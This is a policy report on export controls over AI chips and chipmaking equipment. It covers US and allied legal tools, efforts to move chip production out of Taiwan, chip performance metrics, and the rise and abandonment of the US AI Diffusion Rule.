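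End-use rules require a licence for goods that would not otherwise need one for a given destination, if the exporter knows they will serve a particular purpose. These rules traditionally covered nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that carry them. In October 2022, BIS added the production of advanced chips in China. It initially defined these as processors of 16 nanometres or below, working memory (DRAM) of 18 nanometres or below, and flash storage with 128 or more layers. An American company can therefore sell an ordinary pump to a Chinese waterworks without a licence but needs one to sell the same pump to an advanced chip factory in China.

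End-user rules apply to particular buyers. The US Entity List names foreign companies, institutions and people whose activities BIS considers contrary to national security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to send them goods, often including goods that other buyers can get without one. Huawei, the memory maker YMTC and the toolmaker Naura are on the list. Listing a company is quick because officials do not have to define a technology, but the company can buy through a firm that officials have not yet identified. For years, the United States blocked direct chip sales to the Chinese military, but commercial buyers in China could import the same chips, and shell companies passed them on to the military. The 2022 rules addressed this by covering all of China.

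The United States also controls services. Under the BIS "US persons" rule, American citizens and companies need a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if the work involves no American goods. An American engineer who repairs a Japanese machine in an advanced Chinese factory without a licence may therefore be breaking US law, while a Japanese engineer doing the same job is not.

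### How US law reaches goods made abroad

A control that stopped at the US border would encourage companies to move production elsewhere. Japan had this problem after it began, in 2019, to require individual licences for exports of several chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. According to a World Bank analysis that Allen and Goldston cite, Japanese firms moved production of the chemicals to their subsidiaries in South Korea, where the Japanese rule did not apply.

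US export controls apply to some foreign-made products under two rules. The de minimis rule covers products that contain more than a certain share of controlled American parts. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) covers some products based on how they are made, even if they contain no American parts. A product may fall under the FDPR because it is the direct result of American technology or software, or because the factory that made it uses equipment based on such technology. Each version of the FDPR also specifies which products, destinations or buyers it applies to, so it does not cover everything made with American tools.

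Suppose a South Korean company sells a deposition machine to a Chinese chip factory for $4 million. The machine contains $1 million of American parts, but only $500,000 worth would need a licence if someone shipped them to China separately. Only those parts count under the de minimis rule:

controlled US share = $500,000 / $4,000,000 = 12.5%

The usual threshold for China is 25%, so the sale would ordinarily need no US licence. The threshold for Iran is 10%, so the same machine would need a licence to go there.

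In December 2024, BIS removed the threshold for American content in certain types of chipmaking equipment bound for China. A Korean machine of one of these types falls under US law if its control unit contains a single American chip, even one that costs five dollars.

The Korean company might then replace every American part and buy the control chip from a foundry in Taiwan. But the foundry almost certainly uses American etching, deposition or inspection tools. BIS expanded the FDPR that month so that a machine containing a chip made with those tools also falls under US law. Allen and Goldston conclude that the rules now treat practically every chip in the world as American for this purpose. They describe the whole change as an expansion of the FDPR, although the BIS announcement puts the test for "any amount" of American chips under the de minimis rule.

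BIS exempted equipment shipped from a group of countries, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea, because it expected their governments to apply comparable controls themselves. Under the exemption, an ally can either write its own rule or have its companies follow the American one.

US officials need the South Korean government's consent to search a factory there. Without it, they can still fine a foreign company's American subsidiary, prosecute employees who travel to the United States, or put the company on the Entity List and cut it off from American parts and software, which few chip companies could survive. In 2020, TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei to comply with the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR), and Huawei had to leave several lines of business for a time.

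Huawei later still obtained TSMC dies through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, as The Wire China reported in October 2024. BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule requiring foundries to investigate their customers more carefully.

### From CoCom to the 2023 understanding

After the Second World War, the United States negotiated joint export controls with its allies. These became the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which operated from 1949 to 1994. Its members kept common lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc. A member that wanted to make an exception for a sensitive item needed the others' agreement, so one government could block another's sale.

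Each government still had to police its own companies. In 1987, US intelligence discovered that Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, had broken CoCom's rules by supplying the Soviet Union with milling machines for making submarine propellers. Under pressure from its allies, Japan rewrote much of its export law, which it still uses to control exports of chipmaking equipment.

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996. Its members, now 42 states, agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods, but each government decides for itself whether to grant an export licence, and none can veto another's sale. Russia is a member and China is not. The founding document rules out measures aimed at any particular state, so it would be difficult to use the arrangement openly against China even if Russia agreed.

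Adding an item to the Wassenaar list requires consensus, and members usually get only one opportunity a year. Allen and Goldston find that this can take up to three years even in favourable circumstances, which is longer than the time between many generations of AI chips. The European Commission has accused Russia of blocking important controls on emerging technologies. Some governments now coordinate controls outside the arrangement, an approach officials call "Wassenaar minus one".

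Wassenaar still matters because its members write its list into national law. EUV lithography was already on the list when the United States asked the Netherlands to keep it out of China, so the Dutch government needed no new legislation. In 2019 it let ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer expire. The Trump administration had reportedly shown Dutch leaders classified intelligence about the dangers of the sale. The Dutch defence ministry argued in a 2020 memo that continued exports of advanced chip technology would make a NATO country more likely to one day face more advanced weapons.

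The Wassenaar list did not cover most of what the United States restricted in October 2022, including many AI chips and older types of chipmaking equipment. The United States at first imposed these restrictions alone. In early 2023, it reportedly reached an understanding with Japan and the Netherlands on equipment. The three governments never published a joint text, and each implemented its part through national rules.

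Japan and the Netherlands announced their plans in March 2023. Japan's licence requirements for 23 types of equipment took effect in July, and the Dutch rules took effect in September, 11 months after the American ones. Chinese companies stockpiled equipment in the meantime. According to a Financial Times analysis of customs data, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, compared with $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan.

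Even after the Dutch and Japanese rules took effect, they were narrower than the American ones. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told the Senate in February 2023 that the understanding would leave Dutch and Japanese citizens free to support advanced Chinese factories, would not stop sales to particular companies, and would not specifically cover goods that help China make its own chipmaking equipment. Japanese and Dutch companies could therefore keep selling things that their American competitors could not.

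The allies have since narrowed part of this gap. The Netherlands followed its 2024 rule on older immersion machines with controls on more measuring and testing equipment from April 2025. Japan proposed controls on another 21 items in January 2025. The United States had already tightened its own rules again in December 2024, when, alongside the restrictions on HBM, it extended its equipment rules abroad and added 140 companies to the Entity List. Because South Korea had no controls that Washington considered equivalent, the new rules applied to Korean memory and equipment even when shipped from South Korea.

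### What allied laws permit

The table is based on Allen and Goldston's findings as of March 2025 and adds two later changes, one in Taiwan and one in the European Union. "Regimes" here means Wassenaar and the three other main international export-control groups, which cover nuclear goods, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons.

| Jurisdiction | Can it control items no regime has listed? | Can it control services and repairs? | Can it act against a named company? | Can it act on foreign-policy grounds? |
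|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Partly, if member states have already committed to the control | Only for weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | Only through sanctions | Only through sanctions |
| Netherlands | Yes, for public security or human rights | As in the EU | Only through sanctions | When deciding on a licence, but not when listing an item |
| Germany | Yes | As in the EU | Only through sanctions | Yes, to prevent disturbances to foreign relations |
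| Japan | Yes | Only for weapons of mass destruction | Yes, if linked to such weapons or certain military uses | Only to protect international peace and security |
| South Korea | Yes, in cooperation with other countries | Only for weapons of mass destruction, but another law protects core technology | Only under UN sanctions | Only in cooperation with other countries |
| Taiwan | Yes | Not through export controls, but other laws restrict investment and some travel | Yes | For national security and international cooperation |

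All of these allies have the legal power to control exports of AI chips and chipmaking machines. In the EU, Article 9 of the 2021 Dual-Use Regulation lets member states add items to their national control lists for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used it to control lithography equipment, and France, Germany, Italy and Spain have also adopted national controls. Germany added wafer inspection and dry etching equipment in July 2024. Japan relied on a foreign trade act from 1949.

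The EU's own powers are weaker. It can oblige member states to require a licence for an item, but each government decides on applications and may approve them all. The Commission can add items to the common list only within limits, and for years it depended on what the international regimes adopted. In September 2025 it added chipmaking equipment, advanced chips and quantum technology that Wassenaar had not formally adopted but that member states had already committed to control. The change took effect that November and gives companies one list in place of several national ones.

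Until South Korea amended its law in August 2024, its government could list only items that an international regime had agreed on, so in effect Russia could block a Korean control. The government can now also list items agreed through "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation", which could include a small group such as the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. By March 2025 it had not yet used this power for advanced chip technology.

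Servicing is harder for allies to control. The United States has regarded work on advanced chips as support for weapons of mass destruction since 2022, but its allies do not, so their rules on services do not apply to an engineer who keeps a Chinese factory running. They can still require licences for spare parts, software and technical documents by adding them to a control list. The Dutch government allegedly declined to renew ASML's licence to service and supply parts for some of its machines in China, but Dutch and Japanese servicing of advanced Chinese factories continues.

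South Korea and Taiwan partly fill this gap with laws that protect industrial secrets. Korean companies need government approval to export any of 76 "national core technologies". Taiwan screens investment in Chinese chip factories and reviews trips to China by people who work on its most sensitive technologies. These laws cannot easily stop remote work. A Taiwanese research institute found in August 2024 that Bitmain, a Chinese company, had employed engineers in Taiwan remotely to help design controlled AI chips.

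EU countries have no equivalent of the US Entity List. To act against a particular company, they must use sanctions, which all 27 member states have to approve. Japan keeps a list of foreign buyers linked to weapons and added 42 names in January 2025, but making advanced chips is not enough to put a company on it. In March 2025, Allen and Goldston found no ally that had put Chinese AI and chip companies on a public list as the United States has. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list in June 2025. Taiwanese companies now need their own government's permission to supply either firm, regardless of US rules.

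The legal grounds for a control also affect what governments can say about it. In 2023, the Netherlands and Japan insisted that their new rules were not aimed at China. German officials told Allen and Goldston that Germany's export controls apply in principle to all countries and that restricting one country requires sanctions. A government can often get a similar result without sanctions by requiring licences for every destination, approving sales to allies and refusing sales to China. But it has to justify each refusal, and an exporter may challenge the decision or find a buyer in a third country.

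Legal authority seems to explain only part of the difference between American and allied controls. Japan and the Netherlands used existing laws in 2023 and could have used them earlier. When US officials asked Germany in March 2024 to stop Zeiss from sending optical components to China, Germany already had the power to control unlisted goods, but its government was reluctant to act. New legislation would matter more for controls on services, named companies and production that moves abroad. No ally has an equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule (FDPR), so each can do little about a company that responds to its controls by making the same product in another country.

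### The US defence bill for fiscal year 2027

Most US chip controls are BIS rules, which an administration can change without a vote in Congress. The Trump administration did this when it abandoned the AI diffusion framework. Some members of Congress now want to put controls into law. A later administration could then remove them only if Congress agreed or the law itself allowed it.

Chow (2026) reported in July, in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, that lawmakers were moving to include three export-control measures in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets US defence policy. They chose this bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, the Chip Security Act would require companies to track them, and the MATCH Act would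 press allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment.

The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version the week before because they opposed the war in Iran, as Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*.

House and Senate leaders later agreed to include the three chip measures in a negotiated bill. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) came out on 8 December. It runs to more than 4,000 pages and contains all three measures, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US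 House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*.

The House could vote on the bill as early as that week. The bill would then need the Senate's approval and the president's signature to become law. As of 9 December 2026, the three measures were proposals, and the existing BIS rules remained in force.

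## Can chip production be moved into coalition countries?

The coalition's power over AI chips depends on factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. An invasion or blockade could cut the coalition off from most of the supply it hopes to control. Several governments are therefore paying or pressing chipmakers to build factories elsewhere, mainly in the United States, Japan and Europe.

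TSMC dominates the manufacture of advanced processor dies, and its only factory outside Taiwan for the 5-nanometre generation and below is in Phoenix, Arizona. PolicyRisk's *TSMC Fab 21 Phase 2 (Arizona)*, an entry in an anonymous supply-chain tracker, puts that factory's output at 10,000 to 30,000 wafers a month. The entry is weak evidence, but if it is right, Arizona made between 5% and 14% of the world's 5-nanometre-family wafers at the end of 2025, and none of the newer 3-nanometre ones. Taiwan probably still makes more than 80% of all advanced dies, and TSMC packages nearly all high-end AI chips in Taiwan. HBM production depends less on Taiwan, because SK Hynix and Samsung make theirs mainly in South Korea.

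### How governments influence where companies build

Most of the cost of an advanced chip comes from the factory. Suppose, for illustration, that a factory costs $20 billion, makes 30,000 wafers a month and must recover its cost in five years. Each wafer must bring in about $11,100 to pay for the building and machines. A 35% tax credit on the whole investment lowers this to $7,200, but if the factory finds customers for only half its wafers, the figure rises to $14,400 even with the credit. A subsidy may therefore not persuade a company that lacks orders to build.

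The main US subsidy law is the CHIPS Act of 2022, which provided $39 billion for grants and loans and created a tax credit that is now 35%. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), Samsung's award of about $4.7 billion was 12.8% of its planned investment in Texas, so the credit could be worth more to the company than the award. Only factories that begin construction by the end of 2026 qualify for the credit. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona factory on 4 December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, though it might have done so anyway because of demand for AI chips.

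The US government pays most grants in stages, as companies build their factories and start production. GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, found that by April 2026 the Commerce Department had paid out $13.1 billion of the $31.2 billion it had awarded. Of the money paid out, $7.9 billion went to Intel on unusual terms. In August 2025 the government took 9.9% of Intel's shares in exchange for the funding and dropped the construction milestones Intel had not yet met.

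The government's Intel shares rose in value from $8.9 billion to about $44.6 billion by July 2026, but the government gave up its right to withhold money if Intel's factories are late. It gained some influence over Intel's structure, because it can buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its manufacturing business. That would be very costly for Intel's other shareholders, since the shares were worth about $103 each in July.

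Tariffs can make imported chips more expensive than local ones. In January 2026 the United States agreed to give Taiwanese chipmakers that invest in the country exemptions from future chip tariffs. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*, a company building new US capacity can import 2.5 times that capacity tariff-free during construction, and 1.5 times once the factory is complete. A company building a factory for 20,000 wafers a month could import the equivalent of 50,000 wafers a month tariff-free during construction. Once the factory was complete, it could import 30,000 and make 20,000 locally, which would keep its total tariff-free supply at 50,000.

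These exemptions are worth little while most AI chips enter the United States tariff-free. The 25% tariff that took effect in January 2026 covers some advanced processors but exempts those for US data centres. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of the year with almost no tariff. The Commerce Department was due to review the exemption by 1 July but had not published its findings by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). In September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that companies producing in the United States would not pay future chip tariffs and that others should expect to pay them (*Lutnick*, The Korea Times, 2026).

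Ending the exemption would encourage companies to make chips in the United States but discourage them from installing chips there. Stan cites an estimate by the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, that ending it would cost the US economy $90 billion a year and lead companies to cancel, delay or move abroad about $450 billion of planned capacity. The association's members buy many of these chips, so the estimate may be high.

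Purchase guarantees directly reduce the risk that a new factory will lack customers. In July 2025, Intel said it might cancel its Ohio project if it could not find more customers. That same month, Tesla agreed to buy $16.5 billion of chips from Samsung, which plans to make them in Texas. A government could offer similar security by promising to buy a minimum number of chips or by requiring its suppliers to use local ones.

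Taiwan wants to limit what TSMC moves abroad. After the company announced another $100 billion of US investment in July 2026, the government said it would work to keep TSMC's most advanced technology at home, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). In late 2025 Taiwanese officials described an "N-2" rule, which requires overseas factories to stay two generations behind Taiwan's newest process. The rule affects AI chips less than phone chips, because AI chips have usually moved to new processes later. It still matters for AI chips because Nvidia's new Rubin chips need a 3-nanometre process that no Arizona factory yet offers.

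### What the new factories have achieved

TSMC's first Arizona factory shows that advanced production can be moved. The company announced the project in 2020 and has made 4-nanometre chips there in volume since late 2024. The City of Phoenix says the factory's yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, and *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that it is contributing to TSMC's profits. Apple expects the factory to make more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026. These include small chips, so the total is a poor guide to how many large AI processors the factory could make.

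TSMC finished the building for its second Arizona factory in 2025 but plans to start volume production of 3-nanometre chips there only in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Workers first have to install the machines and get them to produce reliably, and customers have to test their designs on the new line. TSMC began making 3-nanometre chips in Taiwan at the end of 2022, so production in Arizona will start almost five years later.

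The Congressional Research Service and GeekRadar give these dates for the main US projects:

| Factory | Product | Earlier target | Latest target or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona (first) | 4-nanometre dies | 2024, then 2025 | In volume production since late 2024 |
| TSMC, Arizona (second) | 3-nanometre dies | 2026, then 2028 | Second half of 2027 |
| TSMC, Arizona (third) | 2-nanometre and A16 dies | End of the decade | End of the decade |
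| Samsung, Texas | Advanced dies | 2024, then 2025 | Missed both dates |
| Intel, Ohio | Advanced dies | 2026 | 2030 |
| Micron, New York | Memory | 2028 | Third quarter of 2030 |
| Amkor, Arizona | Packaging | 2027 | 2028 |

Companies gave several reasons for these delays. TSMC lacked workers who could install chipmaking equipment, and its plan to bring some from Taiwan led to a dispute with Arizona's building unions that lasted until December 2023. It also cited uncertainty about subsidies when it delayed its second factory. Micron had to plan for the loss of more than 200 acres of wetland. Intel attributed its delay in Ohio partly to weak demand. By contrast, TSMC brought its second factory forward because of strong demand, and Focus Taiwan reported in January 2026 that American customers had urged the company to do so.

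GAO found that 26 of the 36 subsidised US projects with scheduled completion dates would finish in 2028 or later. Intel is further along in Arizona than in Ohio. In late 2025 it began making its own processors in Arizona on 18A, its most advanced process. But it has much less experience than TSMC of making chips designed by other companies.

TSMC's first factory in Kumamoto, Japan, was built faster than the one in Arizona and began production at the end of 2024. It can make about 55,000 wafers a month, but on processes of 12 to 28 nanometres, which are too old for leading AI chips. The Congressional Research Service says TSMC decided to expand there because of good relations with Japanese partners and suppliers, along with local training programmes. The company is now building a more advanced factory next door.

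Japan is also funding Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido with technology from IBM. Rapidus produced its first prototype transistors in July 2025 and aimed to begin mass production in 2027. Prototype transistors are an early step, and the company has never run a factory at high volume. Even if it meets its schedule, it will need customers willing to trust a new supplier with their most valuable designs.

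The EU's Chips Act of 2023 aimed to raise Europe's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030. In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors cited a European Commission forecast of 11.7%. Germany had promised Intel €9.9 billion towards two advanced factories in Magdeburg, but Intel cancelled them in July 2025. TSMC and three European companies are building a factory in Dresden that should eventually make 40,000 wafers a month, on processes of 12 to 28 nanometres. It will mostly supply carmakers and other industrial companies. Europe has little capacity to make advanced chips beyond Intel's factory in Ireland.

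### The journey of a die made in Arizona

In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer made in Phoenix for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips. TSMC cannot yet turn the dies on such a wafer into finished chips in the United States, so it has to send them to Taiwan. There it mounts them beside HBM, which usually comes from South Korea, on a substrate that probably contains Japanese insulating film. The finished chips then go to a server factory, perhaps in Taiwan, Mexico or Texas. A die that ends up in an Arizona data centre may therefore have crossed the Pacific twice.

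If a blockade closed Taiwan's ports, TSMC's Phoenix plant could keep making dies until it ran out of materials or spare parts, but TSMC would have nowhere to package most of them. Intel packages chips in New Mexico, and Amkor does so in South Korea. But Nvidia designs each die for a particular package, so switching would take time, and neither company could quickly replace TSMC's capacity.

Packaging is a bigger gap than die production. At 20,000 wafers a month, the middle of PolicyRisk's range, Phoenix could make enough dies for about 1.2 million of Nvidia's B300 chips a quarter if it made nothing else. That is almost half of the 2.6 million that the world's HBM supply could have supported at the end of 2025. A fairly small foundry can therefore meet much of the demand for AI processors in an emergency, if its other customers give up their capacity.

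TSMC began early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant only in 2026, and according to GeekRadar it has not said which chips the plant will handle or when. Amkor changed the site of its Arizona plant, perhaps partly because residents worried about water pollution. The US government has cancelled or paused its awards for packaging research, according to GAO. This is an odd place to save money, because a packaging plant is probably quicker to build than a foundry, and without one the Arizona foundry is of limited use in a crisis.

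HBM production will take longer to move. SK Hynix was still building its plant in Indiana in August 2026, according to a photograph published with *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. The company plans to stack and package memory there, but the memory dies will come from South Korea. Micron is American but makes most of its HBM in Asia. For a coalition that includes South Korea, this is a smaller problem than the lack of packaging capacity, although a war over Taiwan could also disrupt Korean shipping.

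Skilled staff may be the hardest thing to move. The Semiconductor Industry Association projected that 67,000 of the US chip jobs created between 2023 and 2030, or 58%, would go unfilled. The association has an interest in asking for help with training, but TSMC's experience in Phoenix suggests the shortage is real. TSMC's American factories also depend on engineers in Taiwan to develop each new process, so losing Taiwan could stop the factories from moving to newer processes even if they kept running.

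### Is relocation worth the cost?

Chips cost more to make in the United States than in Taiwan, but the difference matters less for AI chips than for most others. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in July 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona factory cost between 5% and 20% more than those from Taiwan. If a Taiwanese wafer costs $18,000 and provides enough dies for 20 B300s, the processor dies in each B300 cost $900, and a 20% premium adds $180. The memory for the same chip costs about $4,320 and the finished product sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so few buyers would change their plans because of the premium.

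The larger drawbacks are the investment itself and the years it takes. TSMC plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona, and the City of Phoenix expects the state to have about 30% of the company's capacity at 2 nanometres and below when all the announced factories are complete. Most of the rest would presumably still be in Taiwan. Relocation therefore offers little protection against a war in 2027 and only partial protection in the 2030s.

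Partial protection could still be valuable, because losing Taiwan would hurt the coalition more than China. Nvidia, AMD and Google rely on TSMC, while China relies increasingly on its own factories because export controls already prevent TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies. Chips already in data centres would keep working, but the coalition could add few new ones, and China would have a chance to catch up. A second source of dies and packaging would reduce that risk even if it met only a third of normal demand.

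Opponents of relocation worry that it will weaken other countries' reasons to defend Taiwan. Many Taiwanese call the chip industry a "silicon shield" because an attack would damage the economies of the countries best able to help the island. This argument has some force and helps explain why Taiwan limits technology transfer. But even if the United States hosted 30% of TSMC's newest capacity, losing the rest would still hurt it badly, and it had strategic reasons to defend Taiwan long before TSMC existed. Dependence on Taiwan can even help China, since a blockade is a more powerful threat if it would stop the world's AI chip supply. The shield probably does deter an attack to some extent, but nobody can say how much of that deterrence would survive relocation.

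Subsidies can also make allies compete with one another. Germany raised its offer to Intel from €6.8 billion to €9.9 billion in 2023 and still lost the project. When governments compete for the same few companies, they may pay more for factories that those companies would have built somewhere in the coalition anyway. Tariffs make this competition worse, because the United States is using access to its market to attract investment that might otherwise have gone to Japan, South Korea or Europe.

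### Dividing the work between allies

Allies could instead agree to specialise, with two sources for each important stage of production, in different countries. If five members each built a processor foundry, an HBM factory and a packaging plant, they would need 15 facilities. If they shared two of each, they would need only six, and each facility would have more orders to cover its costs.

Under such a plan, Taiwan would keep the newest processor technology and the United States would be the second source, one or two generations behind. South Korea would remain the main producer of HBM, with Micron expanding in the United States or Japan. Packaging capacity would be the most urgent addition, and Japan would be a good place for some of it because it already makes many of the materials used in packaging. No ally could duplicate ASML's lithography machines within a decade, so the coalition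 would do better to stockpile spare parts and keep repair crews in several countries.

The plan would fail if a country kept its output for itself in a crisis. Allies do use supplies against each other, as Japan did in 2019 when it restricted sales of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Members would need to agree in advance how to share chips, memory and packaging capacity during a shortage, perhaps through Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries in the AI supply chain. They would also need to give Taiwan something in return for sharing its technology, such as guaranteed orders for its factories or firmer commitments to its defence.

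## How can a coalition limit where AI chips are installed?

A chip from a coalition factory can end up in a data centre anywhere in the world, so moving production does little to control who has computing power. Governments that want to keep chips in coalition territory have to define which chips they control, choose which countries and companies may install them, and limit how many each may have. In January 2025 the United States published a detailed plan to do this, the AI Diffusion Rule, but never enforced its main parts. It has since relied on deals with individual countries and licences for particular sales. Some members of Congress want to make the remaining limits harder for a president to lift.

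### Which chips count

US rules measure a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,832 (1,979 × 8). It performs half as many 16-bit operations per second, which gives the same TPP, so a manufacturer cannot lower a chip's score by quoting its speed at a different precision.

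A limit on TPP alone would be easy to avoid. Nvidia could divide an H100 into four smaller chips, each with a TPP of about 3,950, below the threshold of 4,800, and let the buyer connect them. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. An H100 die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19, and a quarter of an H100 has the same density. BIS controls data-centre chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their density is at least 5.92. To stay under both limits, a designer has to use a lot of expensive silicon for little computing power.

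Nvidia did this with the H20, its chip for the Chinese market, which has a TPP of about 2,370 on a die as large as the H100's. But the H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes per second from its memory, compared with 3,350 for the H100. A chip running a chatbot has to read the model's weights for each new word it produces. If the weights take up 50 gigabytes, the H20 can read them 80 times a second and the H100 67 times. The H20 may therefore answer a single user faster, even though the H100 can do more than six times as many calculations per second. For this reason, the US rule of January 2026 on chip sales to China limits memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

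### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to send an advanced AI chip anywhere in the world, with exceptions. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archive copy of the regulation, lists 18 favoured destinations besides the United States: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies from these places could install unlimited chips there without a licence if they signed a statement that they would not pass the chips to outsiders. The parent company also had to be from one of these places, so the German subsidiary of an Indian company did not qualify.

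For China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo, BIS would presume to refuse every application. The remaining countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025), each received a quota of 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027:

790,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

BIS would have approved licences by default until a country reached its quota, then refused them. A government could have increased its quota by up to 100% if it gave the United States security assurances. The quota was measured in TPP, so it would have covered fewer chips as chips improved. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the quota would have covered only 22,000 of them.

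Fifty thousand H100s have about 7% of the computing power that Epoch AI attributes to Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle. But a country could receive chips beyond the quota, because small orders and approved data-centre operators had separate limits.

| Buyer | Limit under the rule | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Company based in the US or a favoured ally, installing chips there | None | Unlimited |
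| Any one small buyer outside the embargoed countries | 26.9 million TPP a year, without a licence | 1,700 a year |
| Ordinary licensed buyers in one quota country, combined | 790 million TPP for 2025–2027 | 49,900 |
| The same buyers, if their government gave assurances | Up to 1.58 billion TPP | 99,800 |
| One approved national operator in one country | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
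| Approved operator from the US or a favoured ally | A share of the company's total | Depends on its size |

A country with three approved national operators could have hosted almost a million H100s by 2027, in addition to its quota. To host that many, its government would have needed an arrangement with the US government, and each operator would have had to meet strict conditions. The quota worked partly as pressure on governments and companies to accept those terms.

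Cloud companies from the United States and the 18 allies could apply for a single approval to build data centres in most of the world. In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the United States and these allies, and could put no more than 7% in any other country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) quotes Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, as saying that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier AI in the United States and closely allied countries.

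Suppose an American company owned a million H100s. It would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and at least 750,000 in the United States and the favoured countries together. It could install the other 250,000 elsewhere, but no more than 70,000 in any one country, so it would need at least four countries. If it already had 70,000 in Malaysia and wanted to add 7,000, it would also have to install 93,000 in other places to keep Malaysia's share within 7%. Expanding abroad would therefore have led companies to invest more in coalition territory too.

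The rule's limits on how chips could be used were as important as its limits on the number of chips. Approved operators could not train the most advanced closed models outside the favoured countries without permission, although they could run finished models there for customers. BIS defined these as models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless an openly published model was already as capable. Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* puts the cost of that much computing at about $70 million and notes that no model had yet reached the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, later in 2025, used five times as many operations.

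Operators also had to count their chips for BIS twice a year, remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from their supply chains, and meet the security standard for sensitive US government data. Server rooms could not have windows, and each site needed either guards on constant patrol or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time. These requirements would have made it harder to steal chips or remove them secretly, but would also have favoured large cloud companies that already worked for the US government.

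### Why the United States abandoned the rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before most requirements were due to take effect, BIS said it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). The Commerce Department argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

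The quota countries included several close US partners. In *Trump’s Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions*, Bean lists Singapore, Israel, Portugal, Switzerland, Poland, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the favoured list, although goods normally move freely within the EU's single market. Poland and Portugal had reason to ask why their access to GPUs was limited when, as NATO members, they were already trusted with military secrets.

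According to Steptoe, most critics thought that the quotas were too complex and would push undecided countries towards other partners. Nvidia and Oracle also opposed the rule, warning that it would help Chinese competitors. The objection about complexity is hard to dispute, but the one about China was weaker in 2025, because Huawei could not make enough chips to supply its home market, let alone replace Nvidia abroad. It is stronger over a longer period, because a government that expects to reach a quota in 2027 has a reason to encourage other suppliers now.

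The US government also tried to stop countries from turning to Chinese chips instead. Alongside the May announcement, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips anywhere in the world "risks violating U.S. export controls", according to the law firm O'Melveny. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably designed or made these chips with American technology. A country that bought Chinese chips to avoid the US quota could therefore still face legal trouble.

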